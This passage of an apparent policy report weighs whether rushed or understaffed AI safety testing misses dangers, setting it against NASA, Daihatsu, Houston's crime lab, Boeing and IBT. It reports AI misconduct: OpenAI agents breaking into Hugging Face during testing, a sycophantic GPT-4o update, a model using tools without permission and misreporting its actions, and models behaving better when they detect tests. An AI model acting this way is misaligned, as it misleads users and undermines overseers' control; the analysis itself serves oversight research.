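| Shorter runs bring out less misbehaviour | OpenAI's measurements on one hacking test | Shown for that test, by the company itself |
| Less monitoring lets misbehaviour go unnoticed | OpenAI's estimate after the break-in | Fairly strong, though not independently confirmed |
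| Too little vetting of training tasks makes models more reckless | Anthropic's account and its experiment | Partly shown, with the link to real incidents still a hypothesis |
| Fewer days cause testers to miss dangers | Press reports about GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3 and models of 2026 | Mostly anonymous testimony |
| Refused computing power holds back safety work | Kahn's sources and Leike | Anonymous testimony with one named witness, and about research |
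| Small safety teams miss more | Olson's headcount | Inferred |

The public evidence is strongest for computing power and monitoring, because companies can measure them and have published some results. It is weakest for the most common complaint, that launch dates leave too few days for testing. None of the accounts describes a company that cut a test short, released the model and later found a danger that the missing days would have revealed. The testimony about GPT-4's two months comes closest, but the testers caught the danger it describes.

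Such cases would be hard to find even if there had been many, because the company would have to finish the tests it had dropped on a model it was already selling, then publish the results. By then, its testers would usually be busy with the next model.

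## What happened when other testing units were short of staff and time

Outside AI, investigators have sometimes established what an overstretched testing unit skipped, usually because they gained access to its records after an accident or scandal. NASA, the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu and the Houston police crime laboratory each went through such an inquiry. In every case, the investigators blamed a shortage of people, money or time, along with other causes.

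### NASA before Challenger

NASA's safety, reliability and quality assurance staff checked the space shuttle's parts, tracked faults and were supposed to act as a "watch dog" over the engineers. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets.

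The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) noted in its chapter "The Silent Safety Program" that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had thought to invite the safety staff to the teleconference about the launch, held the night before it.

NASA let its safety workforce shrink after it declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less checking. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Flights were becoming more frequent, and each one produced more faults to follow up. At the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

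The most damaging result was a trend that nobody noticed. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had O-ring trouble in this kind of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half did. If the troubled flights, of which there were at least ten, had been spread at random over all 25, there would have been at most about a 3 percent chance of finding one or none among the first nine. Marshall's head of quality, Wiley Bunn, told the commission that if his staff had put the figures together, they would have seen that "the data just jumps off the page at you."

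One likely cause of the O-ring damage was a safety test. NASA had doubled the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the protective putty, giving hot gas a path to the O-rings. In mid-1985, the project's managers told NASA's head of space flight that raising the pressure would reduce the damage. By then they had used the higher pressure on four joints of a similar type, and all four had eroded.

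The safety staff's paperwork was also wrong. Most problem reports listed the joint as having a working backup seal, although NASA had officially decided in 1982 that it didn't. The error was still there five weeks after the accident.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) judged that a properly staffed and supported safety organisation "might well have avoided" these faults, but its own evidence suggests that staff numbers were only part of the problem. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the commission found that NASA had rejected its engineers' view that the design was unacceptable, then played down the damage in briefings to managers. A larger safety staff would probably have spotted the trend sooner, but it would still have had to persuade those managers.

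The commission wanted a new safety office that reported directly to NASA's administrator, with enough staff and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), published after NASA lost a second shuttle. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

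### Columbia, 17 years later

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing 81 seconds after takeoff. As the shuttle was returning 16 days later, hot gas got through the damaged heat shield, and the shuttle broke up over Texas (PBS, 2003).

By then the centres' safety offices depended on the shuttle programme for most of their money. Each programme in effect decided how much safety checking to "buy", so safety staff relied for their jobs on the programmes they checked. Congress's auditors had criticised this arrangement in 1990 and recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. The shuttle programme had also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half, and the programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had only one person on the safety staff.

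The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that this system did little when the foam struck. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing that could have shown the danger, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without them. They estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. Boeing had just moved this work from California to Houston, and NASA's own assessment had predicted that the move would increase risk because few of the experienced engineers would relocate. Columbia's flight was the first that the Houston team analysed without those engineers' guidance. The safety staff who sat in on the discussions said very little.

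The board found "chronic understaffing" but put more weight on the lack of independence. It recommended a separate technical authority that would control the safety requirements, have sole power to waive them, get its funding directly from headquarters, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA had already announced its own Engineering and Safety Center. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised that the centre would have "direct operational influence on any agency mission", according to SpaceRef's *NASA Announces Independent Engineering and Safety Center*. Universe Today's *NASA Creates an Independent Safety Centre* explained that it would draw on about 250 people from across the agency and report to the director of one of NASA's research centres. That made it independent of the shuttle programme but not of NASA. Its staff carried out more than 850 assessments in 15 years,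 according to NASA's *A Look Back*. Other parts of NASA therefore used the centre, but the figure doesn't measure how often its advice prevented an accident.

### Daihatsu's crash tests

Daihatsu, a small-car maker that Toyota owns, tested its new models to get government approval. A government examiner attended some tests, and for others the company submitted its own results. In April 2023 Daihatsu admitted that staff had rigged side-collision tests. They had cut into the back of a plastic door lining in the test cars, but not in the cars on sale, so that it would break without leaving a sharp edge.

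Daihatsu appointed an independent committee of two lawyers and a former transport ministry official, which published its findings in December 2023 (貝阿彌, 仁科 and 中山, *調査報告書（概要版）*, 2023). The committee held 327 interviews and sent a questionnaire to 3,696 staff, nearly all of whom answered. It confirmed 174 irregularities, the oldest from 1989, and found that they increased from 2014. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) gives the total affected as 64 models and three engines.

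Daihatsu was proud of developing cars quickly and scheduled the work as if every step would go well. When designers took too long or had to change something, testers had less time for the certification tests at the end, because moving the sales date was almost unthinkable. Crash tests destroy the car, and the company limited the number of test cars to save money, so testers often had only one chance and knew that everyone expected a pass. Staff cuts had also left too few people who understood the regulations.

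The irregularities are of three kinds:

| What staff did | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote false information in the official test report | 143 | They reported a tyre pressure that the rules required instead of the one they had used, because there was no time to repeat the test |
| Altered the car or the test equipment | 28 | They set off airbags with a timer because the unit that detects a crash wasn't ready |
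| Invented, reused or changed the original data | 3 | They replaced a dummy's head measurements with those from a rehearsal |

About 82 percent of the cases therefore involved false paperwork rather than a rigged car. For one hybrid model, Daihatsu needed crash results for both sides. It had no time and no spare car to test the driver's side, so staff submitted a passenger-side result twice. Staff sometimes lied about a test the car had passed under harsher conditions than the law required. In one pedestrian test, the impact was too fast, and an employee wrote down a lower speed to avoid explaining the difference to the authorities.

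Few people could have noticed, because from 2013, for many crash tests, a single department ran the test, wrote the laboratory report and filled in the official form, and nobody outside it compared the two documents. An examiner's presence didn't always help either. In 1998, the staff swapped the head measurements after a test that an examiner had attended, using data they had prepared beforehand.

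貝阿彌 and colleagues found almost no sign that managers had ordered the cheating or knew about it. Testers didn't tell their managers about their difficulties because the managers didn't understand the work and couldn't be expected to help. After errors in applications in 2019 and 2020, some staff told top executives that test cars would match production cars only if development took longer, and the company added two weeks. The case came out because someone reported it to an outside body. Employees had used the company's own hotline 1,968 times since 2011, but never to report the cheating, apart from a few suggestions about underlying causes.

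The committee blamed executives more than the employees who had falsified the tests, because the executives had pushed for speed without considering that it might lead to cheating. Toyota (2023) also accepted some responsibility, admitting that the growing number of small cars it had ordered from Daihatsu since 2013 may have been a burden.

Daihatsu suspended shipments of all its current models. It had already moved certification out of the development division in June 2023 and separated the people who develop a car's performance from those who evaluate it. The committee approved of these changes but warned that nothing would change if the two groups went on cooperating to get a pass. It suggested that the groups report to different managers and work in different places. The Japanese transport ministry's order, *自動車の型式指定申請に係る違反の是正命令* (2024), gave the company a month to produce a plan and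 then required it to report on the plan every quarter.

The cars seem to have been mostly sound. Daihatsu reviewed 142 irregularities involving cars and engines for the Japanese market and concluded that in 141 the product met the standards or its stated specifications, according to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023). The remaining one might not have. Daihatsu's own review is weaker evidence than the committee's findings, but if it is right, lack of time made the tests untrustworthy much more often than it made the cars unsafe. The cheating could continue for so long because there were few bad accidents to expose it.

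### Houston's crime laboratory

The Houston Police Department's crime laboratory tested drugs, guns, blood and DNA for criminal cases. In November 2002 a local television station, KHOU, broadcast an investigation of the laboratory's DNA work. Outside auditors inspected it the next month, and the police stopped its DNA testing.

Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the US Justice Department, later led an independent investigation that reviewed more than 3,500 cases. In his final report in 2007, he blamed years of inadequate support from the city and the police, weak managers, poor quality control and the DNA section's isolation from outside scientists. The laboratory had too few trained staff, and its roof leaked onto the floor where they worked. It was not accredited in those years, so no outside body regularly inspected its methods.

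Bromwich's team found major problems in about a third of the DNA cases it reviewed. Some analysts had left out results that didn't fit the police's theory, or made a match sound much stronger than it was. Two analysts in the drugs section had reported results for tests they hadn't done, which forensic scientists call "drylabbing". The most famous victim was Josiah Sutton, who was 16 when police arrested him for rape. A jury convicted him in 1999 after hearing the laboratory's DNA evidence, and he spent more than four years in custody before a new test excluded him.

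Money alone wouldn't have prevented this, since a well-paid analyst can still exaggerate a match to please a detective, and a leaking roof doesn't stop anyone from reporting an honest result. But the shortages and the isolation made each other worse. The laboratory couldn't easily afford supervisors who might have caught bad work, and without outside inspections the city had little reason to find out how bad it was.

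In 2014 the Houston Forensic Science Center, a separate public body with its own board, took over the laboratory from the police. A year later it started testing its analysts without telling them.

### Tests that analysts don't recognise

Forensic laboratories usually check their analysts with samples that the analysts know are tests. At the Houston centre, quality staff instead make up cases with known answers, package them like real evidence and submit them through the normal channels. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed about 900 of these blind samples in toxicology, firearms, fingerprints and other fields. They had recognised 51 of them, or nearly 6 percent, as tests.

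A blind test reveals more than an announced one because people are more careful when they know they are being tested. In an announced test, an analyst can clear the afternoon, repeat a measurement and ask a colleague to look at it, so the result doesn't show how the analyst works on a Friday with 30 cases waiting. An announced test also usually starts at the analyst's desk, while a blind test can reveal that a clerk mislabelled the sample or that the reviewer signed the report without reading it.

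Suppose, as an invented example, that analysts make mistakes in 4 percent of ordinary cases but only 1 percent of cases that they know are tests. Announced tests would give an error rate of 1 percent, however many the laboratory ran. If analysts recognise a share d of the blind tests, the measured rate is 4(1 − d) + 1 × d percent. With d at 0.06, that is about 3.8 percent, so recognising a few samples barely changes the result. The laboratory still needs many samples, because even if analysts made no mistakes in a hundred blind cases, their error rate could be as high as about 3 percent, by the same formula that applies to clean runs of an AI model.

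AI companies face the same problem with their models, which may behave better when they detect a test. They could use blind tests on their safety testers. Someone outside the testing team could train a dangerous habit into a model, then put that model in the team's normal queue just before a busy launch. If the team missed it, managers would learn something they couldn't learn from staff numbers. The model would need secure handling, and a team with four days might resent spending one on a decoy. Houston's experience suggests that blind tests are a practical way to find out whether testers have enough time, though a convincing dangerous model is much harder to make than a DNA sample with a known answer.

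### Shortcuts, paperwork and late discoveries

In all three organisations, people got used to shortcuts that hadn't yet hurt anyone. Shuttle managers had seen foam hit the shuttle for 22 years and come to treat it as a maintenance matter. NASA also listed 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and had waived its design rules for 3,233 of them. More than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Daihatsu's testers told themselves that a car which had passed a harder test during development would have passed the official one too. They were usually right, which made the next shortcut easier to justify.

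Some testers also filed documents for work they had not done. A false form from Daihatsu looked like an honest one, as did a drug report from a Houston analyst who had never opened the sample. The only way to catch this is to compare the document with the raw data or repeat the test. Retesting stored evidence freed Sutton, and stored model weights would similarly let an investigator repeat an AI company's test years later.

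Outsiders exposed the faults in Houston and at Daihatsu only after many years, and at NASA only after two accidents. But an outside body isn't enough by itself. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to watch over NASA after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and both shuttle accidents happened after that. The panel apparently never looked at the booster joint before Challenger. In 1996 it concluded that handing much of the shuttle's safety work to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later another review team warned that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's control of risk, but NASA still lost Columbia. The panel had a very broad remit and could only advise. An AI auditor with six people and no power over a release could easily end up in the same position.

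### Why three failures can't give a failure rate

Investigators examined these organisations because something had gone wrong, so the cases are a poor guide to how often short-staffed testers fail. If 900 of 1,000 testing units were short of staff, and 2 percent of both the short-staffed and the well-staffed units failed, there would be 18 failures among the short-staffed units and two among the rest. Investigators would find a staff shortage in nine out of ten failures, even though shortages had no effect on the failure rate. Most units probably do complain of too few people, and employees have good reason to mention it when an investigator asks what went wrong.

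To measure the effect, researchers would need to know about the units that didn't fail. Toyota's figures give some idea of the numbers involved. In 2024 it explained six certification problems of its own. Toyota said it gets about 50 models approved each year and had submitted about 7,000 reports in ten years. These figures don't give a failure rate either, because one problem could affect several reports and others may never have come to light, but they do show how few of a carmaker's tests become publicly known as failures.

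The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at organisations with good safety records. The US Navy's nuclear reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, though that record is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. The Navy's programme for preventing submarine floods was relatively immune to budget pressure. In both the reactor and flood-prevention programmes, the people who set technical requirements didn't answer to managers with a schedule to meet.

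The board's most useful comparison is between US Air Force and commercial rocket launches. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit with about 2,200 technical staff and no schedule or cost pressure, independently checks the Air Force launches. Those had a failure probability of 2.9 percent, against 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The independent checks very probably don't explain all of this difference of about 12 failures per 100 launches, because the Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets or spent more on building them. The board also picked these organisations because they were successful, which biases the evidence in the opposite direction to choosing failures. Other organisations may have had generous budgets and independent checkers and failed anyway.

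These cases also differ from AI testing in how clearly the tests were defined. Daihatsu's testers had to add exactly 20 kilopascals to the normal tyre pressure for one test, so investigators could say with confidence that a report was false. Houston's analysts used established methods, and another laboratory could repeat their DNA tests. Nobody has set a comparable number of runs, hours or attempts for testing whether an AI model can help to make a weapon.

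## Whether testers inside a company can deliver bad news

A testing team can test well and still fail to stop a danger because someone softens, ignores or hides the results. Often nobody has to lie, since a warning can weaken a little each time someone passes it on.

### Boeing employees who signed for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing employees have done this since 2009 under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program.

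Boeing proposes plans for showing that the aircraft meets each safety rule, and the FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate. For a delegated plan, Boeing's engineers do the tests and analysis, and other Boeing employees, called "unit members", judge whether the results satisfy the rule. The unit members sign on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA then issues the certificate. Under an older system, the FAA appointed the people in this role individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under ODA, Boeing chose them and they answered to Boeing managers.

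The FAA delegated more of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing over time. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, it initially delegated 28 of 87 plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the ODA unit, supervised by an FAA office with about 45 staff, or one for every 33 Boeing employees.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had evidence before the crashes that its unit members felt pressure. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived "potential undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey measured perceived pressure, which doesn't always change what people sign. But employees who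 are afraid to report pressure are probably reluctant to report a bad result too.

In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported on how the FAA had certified the aircraft. They found signs of undue pressure on unit members, and found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. They recommended that unit members be able to talk openly to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

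In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee described a worse failure. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four unit members knew about the session, but the committee's investigators found no sign that any of them had told the FAA, even though the scheme existed to pass on this kind of finding.

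Congress changed the law that December. The FAA now has to approve each new unit member and assign its own advisers to talk to them. A supervisor who interferes with a unit member's work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers' employees also gained the whistleblower protection that airline employees already had.

The pressure continued. In 2021 the FAA surveyed 32 of the roughly 1,400 people then in the unit, and 35 percent described problems such as pressure or obstacles to openness. The sample was so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent, even if the FAA chose it at random.

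In February 2024, after five years of scandal and a new law, an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to give managers fewer chances to interfere. However, the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough, and that employees doubted they could report safety problems without suffering for it.

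The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing each new plane's final airworthiness certificate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks.

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that without delegation, the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. American airliners also became extremely safe while the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, so delegation can be compatible with safety. But an AI company's testers have even less independence than Boeing's unit members did, because they don't sign on behalf of a regulator, and in most places no regulator expects reports from them.

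### The laboratory that invented its results

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, did more than a third of America's toxicology testing, by common estimates. It tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals. Regulators relied on its reports to decide what companies could sell, but seldom looked at the records behind them.

In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined one of IBT's drug studies and found results he couldn't believe. Investigators then discovered that in one room, which the staff called the Swamp, a faulty watering system had soaked the cages and rats had died in large numbers. Staff marked some of them "TBD", for "too badly decomposed" to examine. They also replaced dead animals with new ones without recording the change, and made up results for tests they had never done. American and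 Canadian officials later reviewed 801 IBT studies of pesticides and rejected 594 of them, or 74 percent. In 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

IBT was a contractor that manufacturers paid, so it also belongs to the argument about who should pay an auditor. But the FDA's remedy dealt with what happens inside a laboratory. Its Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in 1979, make it hard to change a result without leaving a trace:

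1. Before a study starts, the laboratory writes a protocol that sets out what it will do and measure. One scientist, the study director, takes responsibility for the whole study. Any later change needs a written reason and a signature.
2. Staff record each measurement when they make it, with the date and their initials. If they correct an entry, they have to leave the original legible and explain the correction.
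3. A quality assurance unit inspects the study while it is going on. Its members can't inspect a study that they are helping to run. They report serious problems at once to the study director and to management, and send both regular written reports.
4. The unit compares the final report with the raw data. It then signs a statement, which goes into the report, giving the dates of its inspections and the dates when it told management what it had found.
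5. The laboratory puts the protocol, raw data, specimens and final report in an archive and keeps them for years. The usual minimum is two years after the FDA approves the product, or five after the company submits the study.
6. FDA inspectors visit the laboratory, choose a study and trace its figures back to the raw data. The FDA can reject a study or disqualify the laboratory, and it won't consider a study from a laboratory that refuses an inspection.

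FDA inspectors can check that a laboratory's quality assurance unit is doing its job, but they don't normally get to read its list of problems. The FDA gives up some information so that people inside the laboratory stay frank with one another. Staff might write down fewer criticisms if they knew the government would read every one.

The FDA inspector would be hard to copy, but an AI company could copy the rest of this fairly cheaply because its computers already record much of what happens in a test. The protocol would list the planned tests and the number of attempts. The raw data would include the transcripts, the exact version of the model and the computing power the testers used. Someone outside the testing team would compare these with the system card and sign a statement in it. If the testers planned 20 tests and the system card described only the 15 that went well, the signer would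 have to explain the missing five or refuse to sign.

A laboratory can follow all of these rules and still use a method too crude to find the harm. In 2009 John Peterson Myers and a group of other scientists complained that regulators had favoured industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, because those studies complied with Good Laboratory Practice. An AI company could likewise keep perfect records of a biology test that is too weak to detect a danger.

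### A doubt without a number

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described the decision in early May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

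The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but had no specific test for it before launch. Its leaders launched the update on the strength of the test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

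The testers spoke up, the people in charge heard them, and nobody seems to have hidden anything. But the testers couldn't say how large the problem was, while the people who favoured a launch had measurements. The testers most likely to notice a new danger will often be unable to say how large it is, because nobody has built a test for it yet.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them well and the user trials looked good. The rule is sensible, but it would help to know how often expert testers have doubts about a model that turns out to be fine. If they have doubts about half of all launches, managers will soon learn to ignore them.

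### Warnings about the tests themselves

Two OpenAI employees later gave a more specific warning than the GPT-4o testers had, this time about how the company ran its tests. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two e-mailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no new security measures followed.

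OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. But these employees had already taken theirs to the top of the company. OpenAI doesn't blame a deadline in its analysis of the break-in, so the e-mails the newspaper saw are the best public evidence that the launch schedule mattered. The e-mails don't prove that better monitoring would have come in time, but OpenAI's estimate of what its new monitors would have caught suggests that it might have.

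OpenAI also had a chance to disclose the warnings to Congress. In late October, 20 House Democrats complained that the company had left the warnings out of its 31 August answer to an earlier letter (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has yet tested this allegation. If the case goes far enough, it may produce internal records that would show who knew what.

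### Who has the whole picture

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

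The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both accept that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate dangers, such as biological threats and hacking, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI adds that these staff report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The change may also have been gradual. In April 2025, after the preparedness team changed leaders for the second time in a year, OpenAI told a journalist that several teams shared the preparedness work.

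Splitting the work could make bad news easier or harder to deliver. A biologist who sits with the people building the model can get a problem fixed just by talking to them. But a single team can notice that a model is slightly worrying in four areas at once and tell the company not to release it. If four people each report a small problem, someone has to consider them together. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had an overall view of the risks, but OpenAI may expect Jain or the Safety Advisory Group to provide one. An outsider would need to compare what each specialist wrote with what reached Jain or the group before a launch.

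### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

The three had spent months warning colleagues about new model designs that might hide more of a model's reasoning. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. On 1 September a news site published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and the company began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their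 personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the private messaging app Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) prints the full text of the company's main statement, published on 9 October.

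| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, in a "significant breach of trust" | They had raised safety concerns and worked closely with outsiders |
| Details | The company keeps employment matters private | Nobody explained in writing what they had mishandled |
| Messages on Signal | The company hadn't approved the app, though this wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
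| Contact with outsiders | Many of its researchers work with safety groups | Korbak says that talking to METR was his job |
| An executive's e-mail | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself | Wang says the company told her that she had repeatedly opened it, and that she had opened one message by mistake and reported it |

Both accounts could be partly true. An AI company has good reason to protect its designs, and it can't let employees decide which secrets to share. But an employee can also break a rule that the company enforces mainly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would show which happened. Its statement praised the three for challenging ideas and agreed with them that the industry should keep models' reasoning visible. This fits poorly with the claim that OpenAI got rid of them for holding that view, but their dealings with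 outsiders may still have annoyed someone.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Employees still at the company have seen three colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an outside evaluator, and haven't learned which rule those colleagues had broken. A cautious person might stop talking to evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva (2026) republished. This is second-hand testimony from a man in a dispute with the company, and OpenAI contests it. An anonymous survey like Boeing's would be better evidence.

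*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. The company signed agreements with four outside groups the following month, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to end such work hasn't come true. According to thezvi, all three think the terms of those agreements fall short of what Altman had promised.

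### The model that OpenAI held back

The best evidence that testers inside a company can deliver bad news came three days before OpenAI dismissed the researchers. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of what its own tests had found. Jain said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model would use outside tools and services without asking permission.

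The result was mixed, as it had been for GPT-4o, and a manager who wanted to launch could have pointed to the improvements. This time OpenAI based its decision on the bad results. That was a real setback for the company, which had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and was holding its annual developer conference the next day. Jain's team evidently had enough standing to deliver unwelcome news and have the company act on it. OpenAI had promised to act this way after the GPT-4o update, so it may have learned from that mistake.

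But OpenAI made the decision at an unusual time. It had spent two months explaining how its agents had attacked other organisations, and Altman had just called for slower development. Releasing a more deceptive model that autumn would have looked reckless even to someone who cared only about sales. A similar finding in a quiet year, with a competitor about to launch, would better test the company's habits.

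The decision also covered only the release. Jain said the company wants its models to be safe internally too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. The break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal test. OpenAI will build later versions on the same base model, after looking for the cause of the problems and training the model to behave better.

### Ways to protect a warning

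A reporting line to the board reduces the number of managers a warning has to pass through. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning passes through three managers, and each has an 80 percent chance of passing it on without softening it. It reaches the top intact with probability 0.8³, or about 51 percent. If the head of testing can also write directly to a board committee, as a head of internal audit would, most of that loss disappears. The OpenAI e-mails show a limit of this approach, since no manager had softened them, but they went to executives who also cared about the release date. A board committee would need to be less attached to that date and have some power over it. It would also have to control the testers' pay, because Boeing's experience suggests that a new reporting line doesn't help much if the old managers still influence salaries.

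Keeping a written record of overruled objections would take very little effort. Before each launch, any tester could file a short objection, and the executive who overruled it would have to sign a written reason. People think harder about a decision when their name is on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure for its own staff. An employee can submit a "differing professional opinion", a panel reviews it, and the employee gets a written decision and can appeal. Before GPT-4o launched, someone would have had to write down why a small user trial counted for more than the unease of expert testers, though the company might have launched it anyway.

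Such a record would also show how well testers' objections predict bad launches. Suppose testers object to ten of 40 launches and managers overrule eight of those objections. If three of those eight launches go badly, compared with one of the 30 that drew no objection, the failure rates would be about 38 percent and 3 percent, and managers would have a strong reason to listen next time. If the rates were about the same, the testers would need better tests or better ways to express their doubts.

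Lawyers may dislike signed objections, which would be very useful to someone suing the company. Testers who know this may write less, or managers may encourage them to raise concerns in person. The FDA faced the same difficulty with quality assurance units and chose to leave their lists of problems out of routine inspections. An AI company could similarly give the record of objections to its board and auditors, while a regulator checked only that the record existed and that someone had answered each objection.

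The October dismissals are the best argument for protecting contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. The rules could name the evaluators, list the few subjects that are off limits and provide an approved channel, so that staff wouldn't have to use Signal. Anthropic has done part of this by telling employees that they should share information with METR, except in a few categories. A company could also promise that before dismissing anyone over such a conversation, it would give a written reason and have someone outside the management line review the decision. Rules like these would have made it easier to establish whether the OpenAI researchers had broken one.

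The company can read what staff say through an approved channel, so an employee who wants to report that a vice president buried a result might prefer to talk elsewhere. Evaluators therefore also need a way to talk to staff in private, and companies need to accept that they will sometimes learn of these conversations only afterwards. Evaluators may also be limited in how they can use what they hear. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, for example, restricts what Apollo may publish from such conversations.

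Whistleblower laws protect people who give up on raising a problem internally and go to an outside body, as the person who exposed Daihatsu's cheating did. But even where the law forbids retaliation, a dismissed employee still has to argue about the company's motives afterwards, and the company often gives another reason for the dismissal. Boeing's workers have had stronger protection since 2020, yet many were still nervous about speaking up in 2024. California's law for AI companies covers reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it probably wouldn't cover a conversation with METR. These laws also work best for someone with evidence of a serious danger or a broken law, so a tester who only feels that a new model is slightly off has nothing to report to the attorney general.

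## Whether an auditor paid by the company stays honest

An outside auditor does not report to a manager at the AI company but usually works under a contract with it. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, it can hire a different one the next year, and it has a reason to do so if the auditor reports many faults at the company. Industrial Bio-Test, the laboratory that fabricated results from animal tests, worked for the manufacturers whose products it tested.

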